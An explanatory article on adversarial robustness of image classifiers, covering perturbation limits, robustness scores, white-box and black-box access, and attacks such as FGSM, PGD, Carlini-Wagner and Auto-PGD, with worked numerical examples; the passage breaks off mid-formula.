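# Black-box and white-box attacks on image classifiers, and why random noise, occlusion and rotation are weaker tests of robustness

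## Image classifiers, small changes to images, and how robustness is scored

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, which compute the label through a long series of simple arithmetic operations. The constants in those operations, called weights, come from training on pictures with known labels. A perturbation is a change to a picture that should not change its correct label, such as grain from a cheap camera or a slight tilt. A classifier is robust to the extent that its label stays correct under perturbations.

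Researchers test robustness in two broad ways. They change pictures at random and count the classifier's mistakes, or they search for a particular change that causes a mistake. The search is called a white-box attack if it uses the network's weights, and a black-box attack if it uses only the network's answers or a substitute network. A classifier can do well on the random test and still get almost every picture wrong under the search, even when the pictures and the size of the changes are the same.

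### From pixels to a label

A computer stores a picture as numbers. Each picture in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection, is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, for a total of 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers form a vector x with d = 3,072 entries, so every possible picture is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Image files usually hold each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1.

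Most experiments on robustness use one of a few public collections:

- MNIST: 70,000 handwritten digits in shades of grey, 28 × 28 pixels, so d = 784.
- CIFAR-10: 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, among them cats, ships and trucks.
- ImageNet: over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. At the common size of 224 × 224 pixels, d = 150,528.
- LISA: American traffic signs, from video shot on the road.
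- GTSRB: the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark, over 50,000 pictures of signs in 43 classes.

The network turns x into one score per class, f(x)₁, f(x)₂ and so on, and the predicted label is the class with the highest score. The loss L(x, y) measures how poorly those scores match the correct label y. It is usually cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and 0.01 gives about 4.6.

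The gradient of the loss with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, is a list of d numbers, one for each pixel value. Each number is the rate at which the loss rises when that value increases slightly while the others stay fixed. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights instead, with the image held fixed. Anyone who has the input gradient can tell whether slightly raising or lowering each of the 3,072 values would make the network's answer worse.

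If a picture of a cat is changed in small steps into a picture of a dog, the network's label eventually changes. The points where labels change form the decision boundary, a surface that divides the space of pictures into regions with one label each. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define the error set E as all the points that the network labels wrongly. They assume that an altered picture keeps the correct label of the original, which excludes changes drastic enough to turn the cat into a dog. For a correctly labelled picture, the distance to the nearest point of E is the size of the smallest change that causes a mistake. Random testing measures how much of the space around the picture E fills, whereas an attacker needs only one point of E within reach.

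*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) includes a sketch of two groups of points, in which each point stands for a picture. A straight line separates the groups perfectly, but it cuts through some of the small squares around the points, which represent the allowed changes to each picture. A boundary that keeps every square entirely on its correct side has to bend much more. Mądry and colleagues concluded that a robust network needs more capacity than one that only has to classify unaltered pictures correctly.

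### How large a change is

Write δ for the list of amounts added to the d pixel values. Two measures of its size dominate the literature:

- ℓ∞ size: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value.
- ℓ2 size: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²), ordinary straight-line distance.

A limit on either size defines a perturbation set, which contains all the changes a test allows. The most common limit on CIFAR-10 is an ℓ∞ size of 8/255. On the 0-to-255 scale, each value may move by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range, so a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values may move at once, each up or down. If they all move by the full 8 steps, the ℓ2 size is 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74. Changing a single value from 0 to 255 gives a smaller ℓ2 size of 1, but the ℓ∞ size is also 1, about 32 times the limit.

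The limit of 8/255 rests more on convention than on argument. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that a classifier should not react to changes smaller than 1/255 of the range, because an 8-bit image cannot record them. A limit of 8/255 is eight times larger. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's standard leaderboard, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted 8/255 from earlier work on the ground that no change of that size should alter an image's true label. They use 4/255 for ImageNet and 0.5 for ℓ2 tests on CIFAR-10. Some limit is necessary because, as Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may change each value by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

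*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness? (2021)* argues that 8/255 is too large a limit, because even simple detection algorithms catch almost all images that the leaderboard's attacks have altered by that much. This is a fair objection when estimating how often an attack would succeed against a system that screens images with a detector, but a weaker one when testing the classifier itself, because the altered images still have the same correct labels.

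A limit on pixel distance also excludes many changes that don't affect what a person recognizes in an image. Rotating a photograph by ten degrees, for example, leaves its subject clear but can change many pixel values by far more than 8/255. Tests of rotation therefore define the perturbation set by angle, such as every rotation up to 30 degrees. Croce and colleagues call robustness to small ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes necessary but not sufficient.

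### The discovery of 2013

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that deep networks can misclassify an image after a tiny change to it. For an image x and a chosen wrong label, they searched for the smallest change r, measured by ℓ2 norm, that makes the network give x + r that label while keeping every pixel value within its legal range. Goodfellow and colleagues later reported that, on ImageNet, the human eye could not tell the altered images from the originals. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples.

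The comparison with random changes comes from MNIST networks that misclassified about 2% of unaltered digits. When the researchers chose changes of about 0.06 per pixel, on the 0-to-1 scale, for a particular network, its error rate rose to 100%. Gaussian noise of the same size left the error rate between 2.2% and 2.6%. The 100% is expected, since the search continued until the label flipped, but it is striking that such small changes were enough and that equally large random changes had so little effect.

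*Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses a toy problem to show that a highly accurate classifier can still be fooled by small changes to an image. Each picture has 5 × 5 pixels and contains one bright line, vertical in one class and horizontal in the other. Every pixel is then brightened by 0.02 in the vertical pictures and darkened by 0.02 in the horizontal ones. A classifier that adds up all 25 pixels gets 5.5 for each vertical picture and 4.5 for each horizontal one, so with a threshold of 5 it classifies every picture correctly. But it relies on total brightness rather than the direction of the line, so darkening a vertical picture by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel, an ℓ2 change of about 0.1, flips its label even though the line is still vertical. Robustness doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since a classifier that gives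 every picture the same label is immune to perturbations but useless.

### Four ways to score one model

A classifier can be accurate without being robust, so a single percentage cannot describe both. Researchers commonly use four scores, which differ in what happens to each test picture before the classifier labels it.

- Clean accuracy: the share of unaltered pictures that get the correct label.
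- Average-case accuracy: the share of correct labels when a random draw from the perturbation set alters each picture.
- Worst-case accuracy: the share of pictures that keep the correct label under every perturbation in the set.
- Robust accuracy: the share of pictures that still get the correct label after a stated attack has done its work.

Five invented pictures show how far apart the scores can be. Suppose the perturbation set contains 100 changes, including "no change", and the random test draws each with equal probability.

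| Picture | Unaltered | Changes with a correct label | After the attack | Correct under all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 100 | correct | yes |
| B | correct | 99 | correct | no |
| C | correct | 95 | wrong | no |
| D | correct | 80 | wrong | no |
| E | wrong | 6 | wrong | no |
| Score | 80% clean | 76% average-case | 40% robust | 20% worst-case |

Pictures C and D account for most of the gap between 76% and 40%. Random changes rarely cause errors on them, but the attack finds changes that do. Picture B accounts for the gap between 40% and 20%, because one of its hundred changes is harmful and this attack missed it. Ten random draws without repeats would have had only a 10% chance of including that change.

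*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness (2023)* uses the probability p that a single picture's label stays the same under noise. Average-case testing estimates p, while adversarial testing checks only whether p is below 1. A picture with p = 0.999 therefore gets an almost perfect average-case score but fails the adversarial test. *Probabilistically Robust Learning (2022)*, by Robey, Chamon and colleagues, proposes a standard in between, under which a classifier must withstand most perturbations but not necessarily all. The choice of standard depends on who or what produces the changes. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations (2019)* uses average-case scores for naturally occurring image corruptions, where nobody is picking the worst one. An average also needs a stated distribution, since the same set of perturbations gives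 a different score if mild changes are more likely than severe ones.

In the invented example, anyone can check all 100 changes. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, each of 3,072 values can take up to 17 whole-number settings, which allows up to 17^3,072 altered versions of one picture, a number with more than 3,700 digits. Exact worst-case accuracy can be computed only for small networks, and Croce and colleagues note that the computation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run an attack and report robust accuracy, a term many papers also use for the exact quantity. The reported figure is an upper bound on worst-case accuracy, because a successful attack proves that the classifier fails on that picture, but an unsuccessful one may have missed a change that would fool the classifier, as with picture B.

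The RobustBench leaderboard has examples of how loose this bound can be. Its standard test, AutoAttack, combines four attacks, and a picture counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four. A defence named k-Winners-Take-All kept 18.50% of CIFAR-10 pictures correct under AutoAttack and 7.40% under a more persistent attack. Certification methods give a lower bound by proving that no perturbation in the set can change a picture's label. For one small network on the leaderboard, the two bounds nearly meet, with 32.24% of the pictures covered by the proof and 32.64% still correct under attack. But that network's clean accuracy is only 44.73%, and for networks without special training the lower bound is often far too low to be informative.

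### Adversarial training and the scores so far

Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence. At each step, an attack finds harmful perturbations of the current pictures, and training then adjusts the weights so that the network labels the altered pictures correctly. Mądry and colleagues formulate this as finding the weights θ that minimise the average loss L when each picture x, with correct label y, carries the most damaging perturbation δ in the allowed set: min_θ E[max_δ L(θ, x + δ, y)].

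In 2017, their network reached 87.3% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 45.8% accuracy under their strongest attack at 8/255. The same type of network reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training. By comparison, RobustBench lists an ordinarily trained network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy.

Scores have risen a good deal since. The top network on the same leaderboard dates from 2024. It has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, and was trained with 300 million additional synthetic images. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword (2026)* still ranked it first in June 2026. A variant called MeanSparse scores higher on AutoAttack alone, at 75.28%, but a gradient attack adapted to it lowers its accuracy to 73.10%, so the leaderboard ranks it second.

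Papers on robust models seldom report what an ordinary model achieves, which makes it harder to tell how much the defence reduces clean accuracy. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) adds this comparison for 186 robust models. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the ten most robust average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.85 percentage points below the best ordinary model on record. Part of such a gap can come from weaker architectures. For the 41 models on that track with a published ordinary score for the same architecture, the average loss is 7.92 points. This is still not a controlled experiment, because the ordinary scores come from other people's training runs. On ImageNet, where the limit is only 4/255, the 30 robust models average 73.12% clean and 46.69% robust accuracy, and their clean accuracy is 8.52 points below that of ordinary networks of the same architecture.

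## What the attacker can see and how the change is chosen

Every robustness score depends on which changes the test allows (the perturbation set), what the attacker can see of the model, and how the attacker or tester picks one of the allowed changes. Papers tend to describe the last two with a single word, "white-box" or "black-box", although they can vary separately. For example, a tester who has a network's weights can still add random noise without using them, and a long, careful search is possible even when the attacker sees only labels.

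### Levels of access

The target is the model under test, and a query is one image submitted to it together with the answer it returns. Attackers differ in what they have to work with:

- No model: the attacker has pictures, perhaps with their correct labels, but consults no network at all.
- A surrogate model: the attacker owns a different network, often trained on similar pictures, and can inspect all of it. The target gives no answers in advance.
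- The target's label: each query returns the predicted class and nothing else.
- The target's scores: each query returns the score of every class, or of the few highest.
- The target's weights and gradients: the attacker can run the network privately and compute ∇ₓL for any image.

The last three levels are nested, since the weights are enough to compute the scores and the scores are enough to read off the label. Scores make the attacker's search much easier. If a small change lowers the probability of the correct class from 0.90 to 0.85, the label stays the same, but an attacker who sees the scores knows to keep going in that direction.

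A surrogate doesn't fit on this ladder, because an attacker with a good surrogate and no queries may be better or worse off than one with queries and no surrogate, depending on how closely the surrogate resembles the target. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks, therefore uses separate scales for query access, the detail of each answer, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's initial data. It counts only queries made before the attacker sends the final image. An attacker with unlimited queries may still lack access to the weights, for example when the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside an encrypted enclave that hides its parameters.

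### Two published definitions

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, intended as standard terminology. The current edition (NIST, 2025) defines a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the system, including the training data and the architecture. A black-box attacker has minimal knowledge, sometimes none, but may be able to submit queries. A grey-box attacker falls anywhere in between, such as one who knows the model and its parameters but not the training data.

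That example doesn't fit image classifiers well, because computing the gradient for a picture requires the weights but no training data. Under this definition, someone who downloads a published network and attacks it through its gradients would be a grey-box attacker. NIST's own chapter on evasion attacks, which alter the input of a trained model, requires only the architecture and parameters. HEART's *White- vs. Black-Box Attacks*, a page in the documentation of a robustness-testing library, also leaves out training data and requires the architecture, the parameters and the ability to calculate loss gradients. Leaving out training data is the better choice for image classifiers, because the weights make exact gradients available.

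HEART defines a black-box attacker as having no "information or access to the model" but being able to submit inputs and observe outputs, which makes sense only if "access" means access to the internals. It also lets the white-box attacker approximate gradients numerically, but a black-box attacker who sees scores can do this too. On CIFAR-10, for example, that attacker could change each of an image's 3,072 values slightly in turn and record the change in loss. HEART's definitions don't mention surrogate models. NIST lists transfer, in which the attacker builds a perturbation on a surrogate model and submits it to the target, among the black-box methods but discusses it under a separate heading.

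Other papers define the attacker categories differently. In *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020), a grey-box attacker knows the classifier but not the defence around it. *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs* (2020) uses "no-box" for an attacker who cannot query the target and has neither its parameters nor its training data. The "NoBox" attacker of *Adversarial Example Games* (2020) also makes no queries, but knows the target's model family and has a dataset similar to its training data, which is enough to train a surrogate. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) had already objected that authors were using all of these terms with several meanings.

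The term "white-box" has the same problem. Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, observed that many papers claimed white-box security only against an attacker who didn't know a defence was in use, and pointed out that even a black-box attacker may know this.

### The two meanings of "black-box"

The term "black-box attack" causes more serious confusion about search. In one use, it means an attack that searches for a harmful perturbation using the target's answers or a surrogate model. For example, the Boundary Attack, introduced in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts from a heavily changed image that the target misclassifies, then reduces the change step by step while keeping the label wrong.

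The other use of the term covers changes made without consulting any model, here called model-agnostic perturbations. *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (2019) lists additive Gaussian noise as a simple decision-based attack, one that relies only on the target model's output label. It also mentions uniform noise, salt-and-pepper noise, blur and reduced contrast. *Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* (2020) lists Gaussian and uniform noise alongside the Boundary Attack. *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* (2022) includes salt-and-pepper noise and a "spatial attack" in its list of black-box attacks.

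This classification has some basis, because a noise "attack" may adjust the strength of the noise to the model. The blended uniform noise attack in *Attacking Compressed Vision Transformers* draws several random noise images and mixes each into the picture in steps until the label changes. Only the strength of the noise depends on the target, not its pattern. If the target were swapped for another network, a picture with a fixed amount of noise would stay the same, the blended picture would change only in the strength of its noise, and the Boundary Attack would probably end at a different picture.

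Calling random noise a black-box attack can lead to two wrong conclusions. One is that a network that withstands random noise also resists black-box attacks, although nobody has searched for its mistakes. The other is that hiding the weights protects a model, because random noise did much less damage than changes chosen with the gradient in the MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues. But those two tests differ in search as well as in access, so comparing them can't show what an attacker without the weights would achieve by searching.

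People also apply claims about how much computation an attack needs, or how strong it is, to the wrong methods. *Exploring the role of Input and Output Layers* says decision-based attacks need a lot of computation because they use so little information. This is reasonable for the Boundary Attack, but a single draw of noise takes almost no computation. *Improving the robustness of ImageNet classifiers using elements of human visual cognition* (2019) calls black-box attacks the weakest scenario, but it uses the term to mean transfer from another network without any queries. The ranking may not hold for an attacker who can query the target thousands of times.

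An attacker with a motive may not run an optimisation. NIST describes a case in which researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing web pages had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring. The sample would not have included phishing pages that the detector confidently classified as legitimate, so it doesn't rule out more elaborate attacks.

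### Random draws and the worst case

For a fixed perturbation set, average-case accuracy is always at least as high as worst-case accuracy. Average-case accuracy is the mean of p(x) over the test pictures, where p(x) is the probability that the model labels picture x correctly after one perturbation drawn at random from the set.

Now suppose the tester makes k independent draws and counts the picture as correct only if the model gets all k right. This happens with probability p(x)ᵏ, which is never more than p(x), because p(x) lies between 0 and 1. If a picture keeps its correct label under every perturbation in the set, then p(x) = 1 and p(x)ᵏ = 1, so it always counts as correct. Averaging over the pictures gives:

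average-case accuracy ≥ expected accuracy under the worst of k draws ≥ worst-case accuracy

In the earlier example with five invented pictures and 100 changes, average-case accuracy was 76% and worst-case accuracy was 20%. Expected accuracy is 52% under the worst of ten random draws and 27% under the worst of 100 (with repeats allowed). The attack left 40% correct, so we would expect 100 random draws to cause more errors than the attack. The inequality doesn't determine whether random draws or an attack will come closer to worst-case accuracy. Random draws do well here because, for every picture except A, at least one in a hundred changes is harmful. If only one in a million were harmful, 100 draws would find a harmful change only about 0.01% of the time.

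Taking the worst of k draws also moves the test from one meaning of "black-box" to the other, because the tester has to query the target to find out which draws it misclassifies. With k = 100, the test is a crude label-only attack that uses 100 queries.

The proof holds only if the noise and the attack are limited to the same set of perturbations. Gaussian noise has no maximum size, so some of its values will exceed a limit such as 8/255. A network can therefore score lower under strong noise than under an attack kept within that limit, without contradicting the inequality.

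### White-box and black-box attacks

The best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack if both attackers have the same perturbation set, computing time, surrogates and data. This is because an attacker with the weights can run the network on a private computer and answer every query that a black-box attack makes. If a black-box attack leaves 60% of the pictures correctly classified, the white-box attacker can run the same attack and get the same 60%. *Confusing and Detecting ML Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors* (2020) includes this ability in its definition of white-box access, under which anyone who knows the parameters can feed the network any input and observe the output.

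*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concludes that robustness in a white-box evaluation implies robustness to black-box attackers, but not the reverse. This holds only to the extent that the evaluation approximates the best white-box attack, and a single gradient method may be much weaker.

Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before the network sees it. Rounding usually removes a tiny change to a value, so the exact gradient is zero almost everywhere and gives the attacker no direction to follow. Changes of up to 8/255 can still push many values across a rounding boundary and cause a mistake. This is called gradient masking, because harmful perturbations still exist but the gradient no longer leads to them. An attack that only reads labels doesn't need the gradient. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (2021)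 notes that black-box attacks get around such defences entirely, and that a white-box attacker can often recover by replacing the step that blocks the gradient with a smooth approximation. HEART calls white-box attacks the strongest possible and adds that they can still fail. Both statements are true if the first refers to the level of access and the second to a particular attack.

Among black-box attacks too, an attack with more information can be weaker. Suya and colleagues adapted existing methods to targets that return only the top few scores, and obtained the best results for that setting. Their attack was still weaker than attacks that use only the label. Since an attacker with the top scores could ignore them and run the label-only attack, the result reflects how little work has gone into that setting. In another experiment, they added surrogate models to an older query attack, and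 a newer method that had been reported as better no longer was. Comparisons between attacks therefore mean little unless both have the same access.

### Four hard cases

| Change | Perturbation set | What the attacker sees | How the attacker picks the change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred perturbation | Pixel changes up to a limit | A surrogate's weights, nothing from the target | Gradient search on the surrogate | Black-box attack |
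| Shift between class means | Pixel changes up to a limit | Labelled pictures | Subtracts one average picture from another | Model-agnostic, but not random |
| Shadow placed by querying | Allowed positions and shapes of a shadow | The target's labels or scores | Search over the shadow's position and shape | Black-box attack |
| Rotation chosen by gradient | Angles up to 30 degrees | The target's weights | Follows the slope of the loss | White-box attack |

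A white-box attack on the surrogate produces the transferred perturbation, but the attack on the target counts as black-box because the term describes access to the target. If the attacker prepares twenty candidates and queries the target to find out which ones work, the attack combines transfer with queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack.

*Exploring the Space of Black-box Attacks* (Bhagoji et al., 2017) considers an attack that needs no queries and changes a picture using the difference between class means. Let μₛ be the average of all pictures in the picture's current class and μₜ the average of another class. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the change is δ = ε · sign(μₜ − μₛ), which moves every pixel value by ε towards the other class's average.

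The 5 × 5 pictures of Fawzi and colleagues show how effective this can be. If the bright line is equally likely to fall in each position, the average vertical picture has the value 0.22 at every pixel and the average horizontal one has 0.18. The difference of means therefore darkens every pixel of a vertical picture, which fools the classifier that sums brightness. Random changes of plus or minus 0.021 per pixel succeed only if all 25 pixels move the right way, a chance of about one in 34 million. The attacker chooses both kinds of change without using a network. Real classifiers don't just add up brightness, so the example shows only that a model-agnostic change can be far more harmful than a random one.

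It is debatable whether this change uses no model. The simplest classifier built from the class averages assigns each picture to the class with the nearest mean. It scores class t over class s by ‖x − μₛ‖² − ‖x − μₜ‖², whose gradient is 2(μₜ − μₛ). A one-step gradient attack on this classifier would produce the same δ, so the shift is also a transfer attack from a very simple surrogate. *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks against Deep Neural Networks* (2022) faces a similar difficulty in defining "no-box". It assumes the attacker has only a few pictures, because someone with as many as the target's training set could train a surrogate on them. Reports of tests that use class means should therefore state what data the means were computed from.

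The shadow and the rotation are easier to categorize. A shadow placed at random is model-agnostic, but it becomes a black-box attack when the attacker uses the target model's answers to choose its position. For the rotation, the slope of the loss L with respect to the angle θ is dL/dθ = ∇ₓL · dx/dθ, where dx/dθ is the rate at which each pixel value changes as the picture turns. Computing this slope exactly requires the model's weights, but they help little here. An attacker who sees only labels can try all 61 whole-degree angles from −30 to 30, while one who follows the slope may stop at a local peak of the loss and miss an angle at which the classifier fails.

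## White-box attacks and how they use the gradient

The gradient ∇ₓL describes how the loss changes only for very small changes to an image, but the perturbation set may allow each pixel value to change by up to 8/255. White-box attacks use the gradient to find a larger perturbation that changes the predicted label.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

For a small change δ, the loss follows roughly a straight line:

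L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g_dδ_d

Here gᵢ is the gradient's entry for pixel value i. If no value may move by more than ε, the term gᵢδᵢ can't exceed ε|gᵢ|, and it reaches that maximum when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. All the terms can reach their maximum together, because an ℓ∞ limit applies to each value separately. The most damaging change, as far as the straight line can tell, is therefore:

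δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It needs only one gradient per image. The method uses the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. This suits an ℓ∞ limit, because even a pixel value with little influence can change by the full ε without reducing how much the others can change. Under an ℓ2 limit, a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the others, so the best step is proportional to the gradient.

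For a linear classifier, the formula gives the exact worst case. Suppose a classifier has 3,072 weights, each either +0.01 or −0.01. It multiplies each pixel value by its weight, adds the results, and labels the image "cat" if the total is above zero. A cat picture scores 0.5. The attacker moves every pixel value by 8/255, or about 0.0314, against the sign of its weight, assuming this keeps every value between 0 and 1. Each move lowers the score by only 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96, to −0.46, which flips the label. A step of the same size with random signs typically shifts the score by less than 0.02. The attacker needs to move each value by only 0.5 / (3,072 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0163, slightly more than 4/255.

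Goodfellow and colleagues showed that in a linear model with n weights of average size m, a signed step shifts the score by εmn. The shift grows with the number of pixel values, while the ℓ∞ size of the change stays at ε. They tested the attack on a trained linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset, and at ε = 0.25 its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. That is a large ε, but they argued that people can still read the digits because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or no ink.

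FGSM worked on neural networks even though they aren't linear. One MNIST network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A CIFAR-10 network misclassified 87.15% of altered images at ε = 0.1 (this ε applies to rescaled pixel values, so it isn't directly comparable with 8/255). Goodfellow and colleagues took these results as evidence that networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models.

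*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the assumption behind that explanation. The networks it examined are exactly linear within small regions of picture space and bend at the borders between them. If the explanation were literally true, a picture and its FGSM version would lie in the same region. They usually didn't, and the path in the FGSM direction crossed more borders than a path in a random direction. However, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) tracked the score of the wrong class along the line from a picture to its adversarial version, for 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and found it mostly linear, with a correlation above 0.9. The two results come from different attacks, but they are compatible. The score can bend slightly many times along a path and still change almost linearly overall, so the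 gradient at a picture can still be a good guide to what happens some distance away.

### Many steps: projected gradient descent

When the gradient does change along the way, a sign that was right at the original picture may be wrong halfway through the step. The obvious remedy is to take smaller steps and recompute the gradient after each. Mądry and colleagues made this the standard attack under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. (An attacker who wants the loss to rise is climbing, but the name comes from descending on minus the loss.) With an ℓ∞ limit of ε it runs as follows:

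1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to every pixel value.
2. Compute the gradient at the current picture and move every value by a fixed amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Move any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted value. This is the projection.
4. Repeat the step and the projection a set number of times.
5. Restart from a new random point if the label is still correct.

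In symbols, the step and the projection Π together are xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))).

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120 on the 0-to-255 scale, the limit is 8 and each step is 2. The random start might put the value at 125. If the gradient is positive, the first step raises it to 127 and the second to 129, which the projection cuts to 128. If the changes to other pixels then make the gradient for this value negative, the next step lowers it to 126. FGSM would have moved the value to 128 or 112 in one step and left it there.

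Extra steps and restarts both make an attack stronger. Against their adversarially trained MNIST network at ε = 0.3, Mądry and colleagues measured 95.6% accuracy under FGSM, 93.2% under 40 steps of PGD, 91.8% under 100 steps, and 89.3% under 20 restarts of 100 steps each. The difference between one-step and multi-step attacks matters even more in training. Networks that they trained on FGSM images with a large ε learned to handle that narrow set of changes but had no resistance to PGD. This casts doubt on an earlier result by Goodfellow and colleagues, who used FGSM in training to cut a network's error rate on FGSM images from 89.4% to 17.9%, but measured the improvement with the same one-step attack.

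PGD is not guaranteed to find the highest loss in the box of allowed changes. It climbs to a local maximum, a point from which every small move lowers the loss, and the box contains many of these. To see how much they vary, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several pictures. The runs ended far apart, in directions almost at right angles to one another, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD, though they granted that isolated higher maxima could exist.

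The experiment supports that conjecture for the networks tested. It can't rule out networks on which every run of PGD gets stuck for the same reason, and researchers soon found such networks.

### The smallest change that works

PGD fixes the size of the change and looks for the highest loss. Carlini and Wagner fixed the outcome, a chosen wrong label t, and looked for the smallest change that produces it. The search of Szegedy and colleagues had the same aim, but Carlini and Wagner changed what it optimises. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

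‖δ‖₂² + c · h(x + δ), where h(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ f(x′)ᵢ − f(x′)ₜ, 0)

The function h is the lead that the highest-scoring other class has over class t. Once t has the highest score, h is zero and the search only has to reduce the size of the change. The constant c sets how much weight h gets relative to that size. If c is too small, the change stays small but the label doesn't flip. If c is too large, the label flips but the change is bigger than necessary. On MNIST, values below 0.1 rarely succeeded and values above 1 always did, but the changes grew larger as c increased. The attack therefore uses a binary search to find the smallest c that works.

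Pixel values also have to stay between 0 and 1. Carlini and Wagner write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for every w, so they can search over w without clipping. When they compared versions of the attack, they ran 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 gradient steps in each. That is 200,000 gradients per picture, compared with one for FGSM.

The linear classifier needs no search because its decision boundary is flat. The smallest ℓ2 change that reaches the boundary is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.5 / (0.01 × √3,072) ≈ 0.90. A neural network's boundary is curved, so the attack gives only an upper bound on the distance. Having this bound for each picture is still more informative than a result at a single limit, because counting the pictures with a distance below ε gives the accuracy for any ε.

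Carlini and Wagner tried seven versions of the penalty h. Cross-entropy, which most earlier attacks had used, performed worst, producing changes about three times as large as the best version did. This is because cross-entropy is almost flat around a picture that the network classifies confidently. The gradient they measured was about half a million times smaller at the original picture than at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search was therefore far too large for the rest of it.

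With the better penalty, the attack changed CIFAR-10 images by an average ℓ2 distance of 0.17 when it targeted the easiest wrong label. DeepFool, an older attack that repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest boundary, needed an average of 0.85. On ImageNet, the ℓ∞ version of the newer attack could make the network give an image any chosen label by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel value.

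Carlini and Wagner then turned to defensive distillation, which had reportedly cut the success of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. This defence trains a network in a way that inflates its scores, on average by a factor of about 80 in their copy. The scores are then so far apart that the probability of the predicted class is almost 1, and the gradient of the loss rounds to zero in the computer's arithmetic. Older attacks failed because they had no gradient to follow, an early case of gradient masking. Carlini and Wagner's attack uses differences between scores, which don't flatten out, and it succeeded on every picture. They concluded that distillation had almost no value. Their CIFAR-10 figures show slightly more benefit than that, since the average ℓ2 change needed to reach a randomly chosen label rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but 0.60 spread evenly over 3,072 values is still only about 3/255 per value.

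### Auto-PGD: removing the choices

The tester has to choose a step size for PGD, and a poor choice makes a network look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that with a fixed step the loss soon levels off, so running PGD for longer doesn't help much. With their replacement, Auto-PGD, the tester chooses only the number of steps.

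It begins with a step of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range, so that one step can carry a value from one end to the other. At set checkpoints the attack decides whether to halve the step. With a budget of 100 steps, these come at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. The attack halves the step in either of two situations:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
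- The highest loss found so far hasn't improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size didn't change there either.

After halving the step size, the attack returns to the best picture found so far and continues from there. The long first stretch explores the box, and later stretches refine the best picture. Each step also keeps a quarter of the previous movement, which steadies the path while the steps are large.

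Croce and Hein also replaced cross-entropy. Multiplying all of a network's scores by 1,000 changes no label, but it can wipe out the gradient, as distillation did. Carlini and Wagner's score difference avoids the flattening, though it still depends on the scale. The new loss divides that difference by another one:

DLR = −(f_y − maxᵢ≠y fᵢ) / (f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎)

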